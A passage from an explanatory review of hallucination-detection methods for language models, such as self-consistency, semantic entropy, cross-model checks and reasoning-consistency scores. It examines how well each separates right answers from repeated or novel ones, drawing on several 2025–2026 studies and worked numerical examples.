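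This method has an extra weakness with new ideas. If only one of 21 replies mentions a true detail, the other 20 don't support it, so it looks made up. The decisive step in a long proof could easily be such a detail. A version that checks only for contradictions should be less prone to this error.

Self-consistency voting also samples repeatedly, but to choose an answer instead of flagging one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains of thought per question and kept the most common final answer. One problem described a 60-mile bicycle trip with one stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. The model was asked for the distance between the stops and first answered 40 miles, but two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25 miles, by different methods. On a set of school mathematics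 problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Voting works if correct chains of thought agree with each other more often than faulty ones do. The right answer can win without a majority. If a model gives it 30% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 5% of the time, the right answer will almost certainly win a large vote. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, the right answer will almost certainly lose a large vote, even though a single sample would be right 30% of the time. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that the chance of the right answer winning such a vote approaches zero as the number of samples grows.

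*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting, or taking the most common answer from repeated samples, made two small models less likely to be right on 57% and 66% of 198 hard science problems. Overall accuracy still rose slightly because voting helped a lot on a few problems. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) took 16 samples per question and found that the right answer was among them in 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong.

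### Stable, true and new

All three methods measure how stable an answer is. A stable answer can be true or false, and it can be new or already known. The examples below use semantic entropy.

| Question | Ten answers | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein's birthday | All right | 0 | Passes |
| Product of two 30-digit numbers, with careful working | All right | 0 | Passes |
| The shepherd's birthday, from a model that always picks 1 January | Ten identical guesses | 0 | Passes |
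| The shepherd's birthday, from a model that picks dates at random | Ten different guesses | 2.30 | Flagged |
| A hard unsolved problem | One right, nine wrong in different ways | 2.30 | Flagged |

The detector can't distinguish between the recalled birthday, the derived product and the habitual guess. A correct new answer passes if the model reaches it every time, but if the model reaches it only once in ten attempts, the detector flags the question and gives the right answer the same score as the nine wrong ones.

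A flag of this kind is sensible advice for someone who will read only one answer, since that answer has a 90% chance of being wrong, but it's bad advice for someone with a proof checker. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of producing a valid proof, 50 attempts have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one, and the checker can identify it.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested whether detectors respond more to stability or to truth. They gave 16 open models multiple-choice questions and varied the prompt, for instance by shuffling the options. Llama 2 13B Chat's accuracy on medical questions stayed close to 35%, but for about 60% of the questions, its answer changed with at least one version of the prompt.

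They then tested four detectors, including one based on SelfCheckGPT, on three sets of questions. For each model, they compared a detector's average score for right answers with its average for wrong ones, and did the same for stable and unstable answers. The scores of stable and unstable answers differed significantly (at the 5% level) in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but those of right and wrong answers differed significantly in only six. Ganesh and colleagues' conclusion that the detectors detect consistency, not correctness, is a little too strong, because six out of 12 is far more than chance would produce. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, no detector significantly separated right answers from wrong ones. Stability is little help there because models tend to repeat their mistakes on these questions.

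Ganesh and colleagues also recommend treating a right answer that changes with the prompt as cautiously as a wrong one. This makes sense for a medical chatbot, whose users can't tell which wording will produce the right answer. A mathematician looking for a new theorem would mind this inconsistency much less, since one good answer is enough if someone can check it.

### Errors that repeat

When asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, the model LLaDA answered "baseball" three times, but he plays football. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call such a mistake a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They count an error as self-consistent when the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing.

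Researchers measured how well detectors could tell right answers from errors that varied between samples, and then from errors that repeated. They tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on trivia and science questions.

| Detector | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
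| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy can do worse than guessing. Suppose every repeated error scores 0, while a share f of the right answers vary a little between samples and score above 0. A repeated error then never scores higher than a right answer and can at best tie with it. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1 − f)/2. If 20% of right answers vary, the AUROC is 0.40.

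Semantic entropy's sharp drop in performance is therefore largely a matter of definition, because Tan and colleagues selected errors that did not vary across samples. The other rows are more informative. Token probability also does much worse on repeated errors, but the trained classifier still does fairly well, so the model's internal activity contains some information about which of its stable answers are wrong. The classifier has to be trained on questions with known answers, and it did somewhat worse on a subject it had not been trained on.

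Tan and colleagues also counted varying and repeated errors in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes 20 varying and 10 repeated errors on 100 questions, and a larger one makes 5 varying and 10 repeated errors. The larger model is more accurate, but semantic entropy would miss two-thirds of its errors, compared with one-third of the small model's. These models date from 2024, and much larger ones may not follow the same trend.

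Nobody has established why errors repeat. Tan and colleagues suggest that the cause is misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. Training on people's preferences may also contribute by making a model's answers less varied.

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) found the same pattern with a looser definition of a repeated error, which required only that at least two of three sampled answers to a question were wrong and agreed with each other. Across four models and three sets of factual questions, disagreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.80–0.96 on varying errors and 0.34–0.55 on repeated ones.

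They acknowledge that this comparison is circular, because they sorted the errors by nearly the same quantity that the detector measures. They therefore kept the sorting but, instead of scoring whether the short answers matched, scored how much the full replies varied in wording or overall meaning. Repeated errors were still harder to detect in all 12 combinations, though the gap roughly halved. In a stricter test on one model, they drew 18 samples, using nine to sort the errors and the other nine to score them. The gap remained for two sets of questions but almost disappeared for the third.

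Repeated errors made up between 16% and 77% of errors in these experiments. The share depends heavily on the model and on how a repeated error is defined. For LLaDA on one set of questions, the share fell from 65% to 20% when Darshan and colleagues counted two answers as the same only if each entailed the other.

### A test of how an answer was learned

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, look inside the model to detect errors that it repeats across samples. They hypothesise that a fact learned from many different contexts has broad support in the weights, so small changes to the weights hardly affect the answer. They call this a flat minimum. An error memorised from a few odd examples would instead depend on the exact values of the weights, which they call a sharp minimum. Both kinds of answer can be equally stable under repeated sampling.

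Measuring the sharpness directly would take too much computing, so they use a shortcut. They take the model's answer, pick out the name in it, such as "Christopher Nolan", and compute the gradient g of the model's loss on that name, for the weights in its last block of layers only. Then they add random noise to the numbers that represent the question and compute the gradient again, as g′. The score is

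S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′)).

The first factor is the length of the original gradient, and the second grows as the noise changes the gradient's direction more. If the length is 2 and the cosine is 0.7, the score is 0.6, which suggests an error. If the length is 0.5 and the cosine is 0.98, the score is 0.01.

The theory supports the score only loosely, because the theorem that links noise to sharpness assumes that g is zero, which would make the score zero for every answer. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental. Liew and colleagues tested it on questions that two models answered consistently, rightly or wrongly, across five samples. Its AUROC was 0.70–0.78, compared with 0.58–0.71 for semantic entropy. The advantage ranged from 0.01 to 0.19, depending on the model and the questions.

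If the hypothesis is right, the score measures how broadly the training data supported an answer, not whether the answer is true. A misconception repeated on thousands of web pages should also have a flat minimum. A true fact that appears only once in the training data, a monofact, may have a sharp one, and Liew and colleagues accept that their method may wrongly flag rare facts. They also note that the method suits answers containing a name better than abstract reasoning, so it isn't clear how to apply it to a new theorem. It also requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

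### Asking a second model

A second model can reveal errors that repeated sampling of the first one misses, because models often make different mistakes. Darshan and colleagues asked two models, LLaDA and Dream, for the title of Dickens's last, unfinished novel, *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*. LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one.

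A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a classifier is trained on the second model's internal activity. The final score is a weighted average of this classifier's score and that of a similar classifier for the first model. The AUROC on repeated errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Part of the gain probably came from the second model knowing more. When the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 checked the 7-billion-parameter version, the best results came from ignoring the smaller model's activity. This part of the gain isn't available to developers of the most capable model, who have no better model to use as the second one.

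Other studies find that models share many errors. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong option much more often than chance predicts, especially if both are accurate overall. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

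These findings are compatible with the 9.6%, because the percentages have different denominators. Suppose the first model repeats an error on 100 questions, and the second model answers 88 of them correctly and makes the same error on 10. The models share only 10% of the first one's errors, but when both are wrong, they give the same answer 10 times out of 12. Multiple-choice questions also make agreement more likely, because they offer fewer possible wrong answers.

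In the legal study, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. On many questions, a minority of models were right but were outvoted. A model that makes a discovery is likely to be outvoted too.

Suppose a model correctly solves a new problem in every sample, but a second model can't solve it. A detector that compares their answers will flag the discovery as a probable error. The second model may also fail to recognize the correct answer when it reads it. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a method that flags an answer if a second model gives the answer's words a low probability. A model can't predict most digits of the product of two 30-digit numbers without working through the multiplication, so a correct product and a wrong one would look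 about equally improbable. A model trained on the literature before October 2026 would probably also have found it surprising that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false.

Requiring a second model to agree discards the right answers it can't reproduce. Suppose a model gives stable answers to 100 new problems, half of them right, and a second model repeats 10% of the errors. If the second model can reproduce only 20% of the right answers, 10 right answers and 5 wrong ones remain. Accuracy rises from 50% to 67%, but 40 of the 50 discoveries are lost. If it can reproduce 90%, 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones remain, so accuracy rises to 90% and only 5 discoveries are lost.

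A second model of similar ability can sometimes reproduce even a major discovery, as when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A weaker model may still help by checking the full derivation for faulty steps, since people and programs can often check a proof they could not have found.

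## How these detectors score derived and recalled answers

Suppose a model answers the same question twice, and each run independently has a 60% chance of being right. Both runs are right 36% of the time. If wrong answers are spread evenly over 100 values, the runs agree on a wrong answer only 0.16% of the time, so an answer they agree on is about 99.6% likely to be right. If every wrong run gives the same answer, based on a common misconception, the runs agree on it 16% of the time, and an answer they agree on is only about 69% likely to be right.

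Even 69% is too high for many misconceptions, because it assumes that each run has an independent chance of avoiding the mistake. A model might instead give the same answer on every run, right on 60% of questions and wrong on the other 40%. Agreement between runs would then leave confidence at 60%.

The table also gives the AUROC of a simple detector that flags an answer when a second run disagrees with it.

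| How the model errs | Chance that an agreed answer is right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers scatter over 100 values | 99.6% | 0.80 |
| Every wrong run gives the same answer | 69% | 0.60 |
| Always right on some questions, always wrong on others | 60% | 0.50 |

Calculation errors should vary from run to run. A model that multiplies two 30-digit numbers can drop a carry in hundreds of places, so two faulty runs will rarely give the same product.

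A model should repeat a learned falsehood from run to run, because the same associations influence every run. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, studied such associations by training three small models on invented sentences about 50 pairs of fictional people. The test prompts gave both people's biographies, which mentioned the same institution, so the institution couldn't identify the right answer. The models still favoured the person who had appeared with that institution more often in training. This preference grew as the training became more unequal, up to a case where the institution appeared in 28 of one person's 40 sentences and 2 of the other's.

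But derived errors can repeat too, if every run uses the same faulty method. There are 73,048 days from 1 January 1800 to 1 January 2000. A model that treats every fourth year as a leap year will get 73,050 each time, because it wrongly counts 1800 and 1900 as leap years. Errors about facts can also vary between runs. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, presumably because it had not learned any particular wrong date.

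So sampling should detect errors better in arithmetic than in trivia only if most arithmetic errors are slips and most trivia errors are learned falsehoods.

### Trivia and arithmetic

Tong and colleagues tested several detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. One set of questions was trivia from TriviaQA, and another was school mathematics problems from GSM8K, for which the model wrote out full solutions.

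| Detector | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.708 | 0.503 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.747 | 0.790 |
| Classifier trained on internal activity | 0.873 | 0.806 |
| Removing keywords | 0.949 | 0.747 |

SelfCheckGPT did slightly better on arithmetic, as one would expect if mistakes vary from sample to sample. Semantic entropy did no better than guessing. Both detectors use repeated sampling and scored the same answers, so whether the model derived or recalled an answer can't explain why their results differ so much on GSM8K.

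The researchers' own keyword detector doesn't rely on sampling. It removes the words that most affect the model's choice and measures how the model's preference changes. In one example, the model had to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart, given that the musician was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the All-Stars. It wrongly chose Clapton, who was associated with the All-Stars. If the mention of the record label caused the mistake, removing it should shift the model's preference towards Stewart. The detector did much worse on GSM8K, perhaps because a mistake in a long calculation seldom comes from one misleading phrase. Combining it with SelfCheckGPT raised the AUROC on GSM8K to 0.82, higher than either method alone.

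Tong and colleagues also sorted the model's errors into types. They first tested whether the model had the knowledge or skill that each question required. For GSM8K, they gave it the calculations from the reference solution with the results blanked out and the story removed. For TriviaQA, they removed the background text that accompanied the question and compared the probabilities of the right and wrong answers. They then asked the original question six more times.

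| Type of error | How they identified it | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | The model clearly favoured one wrong answer in the separate test | 47.6% | 7.2% |
| Missing knowledge | It failed the separate test without clearly favouring a wrong answer | 37.4% | 21.0% |
| Distraction | It passed the separate test but got the original question wrong at least five times out of six | 11.2% | 47.1% |
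| Unstable reasoning | It passed the separate test and got the original question wrong two to four times out of six | 2.4% | 20.0% |

The much smaller share of wrong knowledge in GSM8K supports the idea that learned falsehoods are mainly a problem of recall. But in almost half of the GSM8K errors, the model could do the arithmetic and still kept getting the word problem wrong. A model that misreads a story the same way each time will repeat its error even if its arithmetic is correct. The researchers counted how many of the six answers were wrong, not how many matched, so some of these errors may still have varied enough for sampling to detect. They also warn that the percentages for different sets of questions are not strictly comparable, because the separate tests differed.

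On TriviaQA, the model chose between two fixed answers, so any two wrong runs had to match, even if the model was purely guessing. This puts sampling at a disadvantage that has nothing to do with recall.

In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) let models answer freely but told them to be as brief as possible, with a limit of 50 tokens. They propose a new way of grouping answers but also report results for ordinary semantic entropy with ten samples. TriviaQA and BioASQ (biomedical questions) mostly test factual knowledge, while SVAMP consists of elementary arithmetic word problems.

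| Model | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, BioASQ | AUROC, SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.787 | 0.842 | 0.841 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.784 | 0.852 | 0.878 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.767 | 0.869 | 0.890 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.698 |

For three of the four models, semantic entropy worked better on arithmetic than on trivia, the opposite of what Tong and colleagues found. But for those three, it worked almost as well on biomedical facts as on arithmetic. The gap between trivia and biomedical facts was 0.06 to 0.10, so a similar gap between trivia and arithmetic is weak evidence that semantic entropy works better on arithmetic because the answers are derived.

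Falcon may be the exception because it was bad at arithmetic. Raveendran and colleagues set aside each model's most uncertain answers and measured how many of the rest were right. Averaged over different cut-offs, the share was only 28% for Falcon, compared with 59–76% for the other models. A model that is seldom right can't reproduce its right answers reliably. In the two-run example with scattered errors, lowering each run's chance of being right from 60% to 20% reduces the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.60, because most right answers from the first run don't reappear in the second.

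### The problem of grouping long solutions

Semantic entropy scored 0.84 to 0.89 on SVAMP for three models but only 0.50 on GSM8K for Llama 3.1 8B. Both sets are arithmetic word problems, so derivation can't explain the difference. The models differed, and GSM8K problems usually take more steps, but answer length may matter more.

A brief answer to an arithmetic problem is little more than a number, so it is easy to tell whether two answers match. Full solutions can reach the same result by different steps. In the bicycle problem, one solution might place the second stop at mile 45 and subtract 20. Another might add 20 and 15 and subtract the total from 60. Both give 25 miles, but a program that requires each solution to entail the other may put them in separate groups. If it puts each of the ten solutions to every problem in its own group, every problem gets the maximum score of 2.30, and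 the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

SelfCheckGPT is less vulnerable to this. The version that Tong and colleagues used checks for contradictions between the main solution and 20 others. Two correct solutions can use different steps without contradicting each other, so a difference in method has little effect on the score.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) shows that longer answers are harder to group. Qwen3-14B answered 50 questions ten times each under different length limits. With a limit of 40 tokens, all ten answers fell into one group for 32% of the questions. This share fell to 10% at 100 tokens and 8% at 200. The groups depended on how many pairs of adjacent letters two answers shared, so longer answers could fall into different groups just because their wording differed.

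Entailment had a similar problem. Liu took 30 questions for which another method, based on numerical representations of meaning, had put all the answers in one group. On average, an entailment model found that only 19% of answer pairs entailed each other. Many answers made the same main point with different supporting details, and strict entailment treats an extra detail as a difference even if it doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

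Comparing only the final numbers avoids the problem in arithmetic. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* reports that agreement between answers scores roughly 0.7 to 0.8 on average in mathematics, about the same as semantic entropy on trivia. The method of comparison can matter far more than whether the model derived the answer. SelfCheckGPT beat semantic entropy by 0.29 on the same GSM8K answers, while scores on TriviaQA and SVAMP differed by at most 0.12 in the tests with brief answers.

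### When all the samples agree

If all ten answers to a question have the same meaning, semantic entropy is zero, whether they are right or wrong. Liu measured how often this happens with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, by having Qwen3-14B answer 790 questions ten times each. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers were grouped as having the same meaning. The AUROC on those questions was exactly 0.5, because they all had the same score.

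The 40% depends on how the answers are grouped. Comparing representations of their meaning instead of their letters gave 79%. Making the sampling more random reduced the problem. In a smaller test, all the answers fell into one group for 62% of questions at the least random setting, and still did for 38% at the most random.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is good when the answer is right. For example, when asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the model answered ten times that they pass harmlessly through the body.

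Post-training seems to cause much of this agreement. On 200 of the questions, the base version of Qwen3-14B gave answers that all fell into one group 1% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the post-trained version. But the effect varies a lot between models. The figure was 5.5% for a small Llama model and 1% for a Mistral model, although both had been post-trained.

Liu also compared the stages of post-training in two other model families. In Zephyr, the share rose from 0% to 1.5% after training on example answers, and to 4% after training on people's preferences between answers. In Tulu 3, which is based on Llama, it reached only 0.5% after all the post-training. A developer's choice of training method can therefore affect how well sampling works, even if the model knows the same facts.

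These measurements cover factual questions, so they don't show whether post-training makes derived answers equally uniform. Liu tested error detection on 500 GSM8K problems, but with token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.72 there, compared with 0.52 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA, depending on how the answers were graded. This suggests the model was less sure of its wording when it made mistakes in mathematics than when it repeated a misconception.

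The GSM8K figure comes from a single answer to each problem, so it doesn't show that a sampling-consistency detector would also do better on derived answers. It also may not reflect much doubt about particular steps. Solution length alone had an AUROC of 0.85, because longer solutions were more often wrong, and token entropy added nothing useful to length. Length and entropy may both have merely identified the harder problems.

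### The effect of writing out the reasoning

In most comparisons of arithmetic with trivia, the answers also differ in length or in whether they include a chain of thought. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, isolated the effect of the chain of thought by asking the same questions with and without it. They used three sets of factual questions and a set of news articles for the models to summarise, but no arithmetic.

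They tested all 768 combinations of four models, four sets of tasks, three kinds of chain-of-thought prompt, two ways of grading answers and eight detectors. The chain of thought lowered the detector's AUROC in 440 of them, or 57%. If it made no difference on average, we would expect about 384. This is weaker evidence than 768 independent trials would give, because many combinations share models and questions. The count also weights small and large drops equally.

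Cheng and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought harms detectors less if they measure consistency between samples, but their counts support this only weakly. The AUROC of SelfCheckGPT's contradiction-based version fell in 56 of 96 combinations (58%), about the same as the overall rate. The AUROC of EigenScore, which measures how much a model's internal activity varies between samples, fell in 48. AUROC fell in only 41 for a method that examines how the model distributes its attention over the text, although that method doesn't compare samples.

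Their examples make a better case for sampling. When asked for Walter Matthau's first film, one model gave a wrong answer both with and without a chain of thought. With the chain, it appealed to "reliable sources" and its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. The correct answer, *The Kentuckian*, still appeared in 3 of 15 samples in one test and 1 of 20 in another, so sampling gave a little evidence of the error even when the stated confidence no longer did.

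A chain of thought can make a model more accurate but the detector less effective. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7% but lowered the AUROC of token probability from 0.86 to 0.77. The detector was worse at separating the remaining errors from right answers, though more errors did not necessarily get past it, because the model made far fewer. Once a chain has stated a wrong fact, the model may assign a probability close to 1 to the final answer that follows from it.

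*Thinking to Recall* found that a chain of thought can simply help a model remember. A detector may therefore do worse on answers with written reasoning than on brief answers even if the model recalled both, which matters when comparing derived and recalled answers.

### Comparing the reasoning as well as the answers

One way to look for errors within a chain of thought is to sample from the middle of it. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write one solution to each problem, then sampled five completions from the end of each step. The entropy of the five final answers shows how settled the result is at that point. The entropy rose between steps at least once in some solutions and never in others.

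On GSM8K, 93.2% of solutions whose entropy never rose were right, compared with 81.7% of the others. On the harder problems of MATH-500, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%. In a smaller test on 300 GSM8K problems, the total fall in entropy did not predict whether the answer was right. Some wrong solutions had settled quickly on one wrong answer. Of the 221 solutions in that test whose entropy never rose, 69 were wrong.

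These samples are less independent than fresh attempts because they all continue from the same steps. If a solution has already stated that 7 × 8 = 54, all five continuations may use 54 and agree on the result. The method can detect a change in the model's answer, but it may miss an early mistake that the model never corrects. Starting again from the question gives the model another chance to do that step correctly.

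RACE (Reasoning and Answer Consistency Evaluation) compares both the reasoning and the answers from a model's separate attempts at a question. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, designed it for models that write long chains of thought, which can reach the same answer by incompatible routes. In one example, a model had to name the headquarters city of a company founded by Robert Smith. Three of its four answers were New York, but its reasoning mentioned Procter & Gamble in one attempt, the advertising agency Ogilvy in another and Smith Barney in a third. A detector that compared only the answers would have found fairly good agreement, even though the answer was wrong.

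RACE uses a small language model to reduce each chain of thought to the steps that support its answer. It then adds four scores with equal weight, and a high total suggests an error.

| Score | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Answer uncertainty | The sampled answers differ in meaning |
| Reasoning inconsistency | Steps in the main chain contradict the other chains |
| Poor fit between reasoning and answers | The main chain makes the sampled answers hard to predict |
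| Speculation | Many names and other specific items in the original reasoning are missing from the shortened version |

The researchers tested RACE on seven reasoning models, with five extra samples per question. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, its AUROC was 0.77 to 0.81. SINdex, the method RACE uses for answer uncertainty, scored 0.74 to 0.78 on its own. Reasoning inconsistency alone beat SINdex on all five models where the researchers tested the scores separately, so the reasoning steps contain evidence that the answers lack.

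Shortening the chains was important. When Wang and colleagues looked for contradictions in the unedited reasoning, the AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.66. A model may consider an idea and reject it a few lines later, so a contradiction between that idea and another chain is no evidence against the final answer.

HotpotQA questions require joining facts, while TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which consists of questions from Google searches, mostly ask for single facts that a model can recall. For all seven models, SINdex did worse on HotpotQA than on TriviaQA but better than on NQ-Open. The need to join facts therefore had no consistent effect, and performance differed more between the two single-fact datasets than between HotpotQA and either of them.

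RACE might be useful for a new derivation, because if two chains contradict each other, at least one contains an error. But it could also penalise normal research. A mathematician may try a dozen ideas before finding one that works, and a short final proof will leave out most of them. RACE would count many of the omitted ideas as speculation and estimate a higher risk of error. Wang and colleagues tested it on factual questions, where going through many names may be a sign of ignorance, but not on mathematics.

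### Claims nobody has established

All six papers test detectors on questions with known answers, mostly with models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. None measures how detectors score correct human-novel claims. The mathematics problems may not separate derivation from recall, because Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models could complete many MATH-500 problems from memory, and Zhao used a Qwen2.5 model on the same set.

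Detectors would be easy to test on new calculations. Researchers could generate random pairs of 30-digit numbers, ask a model for each product several times and check the answers with a calculator. Nearly every correct product would be new to people. A detector should work well if the model's wrong answers vary between samples and the model multiplies accurately enough to repeat its correct ones.

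Proofs are harder to score because the question often states the conclusion. If ten attempts to prove a theorem all end with the statement of the theorem, comparing their conclusions gives a semantic entropy of zero, even if all ten proofs are invalid. Comparing the full proofs may put each one in its own group, which gives a high entropy even if all ten are valid.

When asked whether a conjecture is true, a model can give different answers on different runs. But only two answers are possible, so all the wrong runs agree, and what the model has read may bias every run toward the same answer. If nine brief answers called the Exponential Time Hypothesis true and one long attempt refuted it, a detector would flag the refutation because it disagreed with the rest.

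A direct test would give a model open problems whose solutions a proof checker can verify, and record each detector's scores before running the checker. The model would need to solve these problems fairly often, because if only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, even a large experiment will produce few correct new claims to score.
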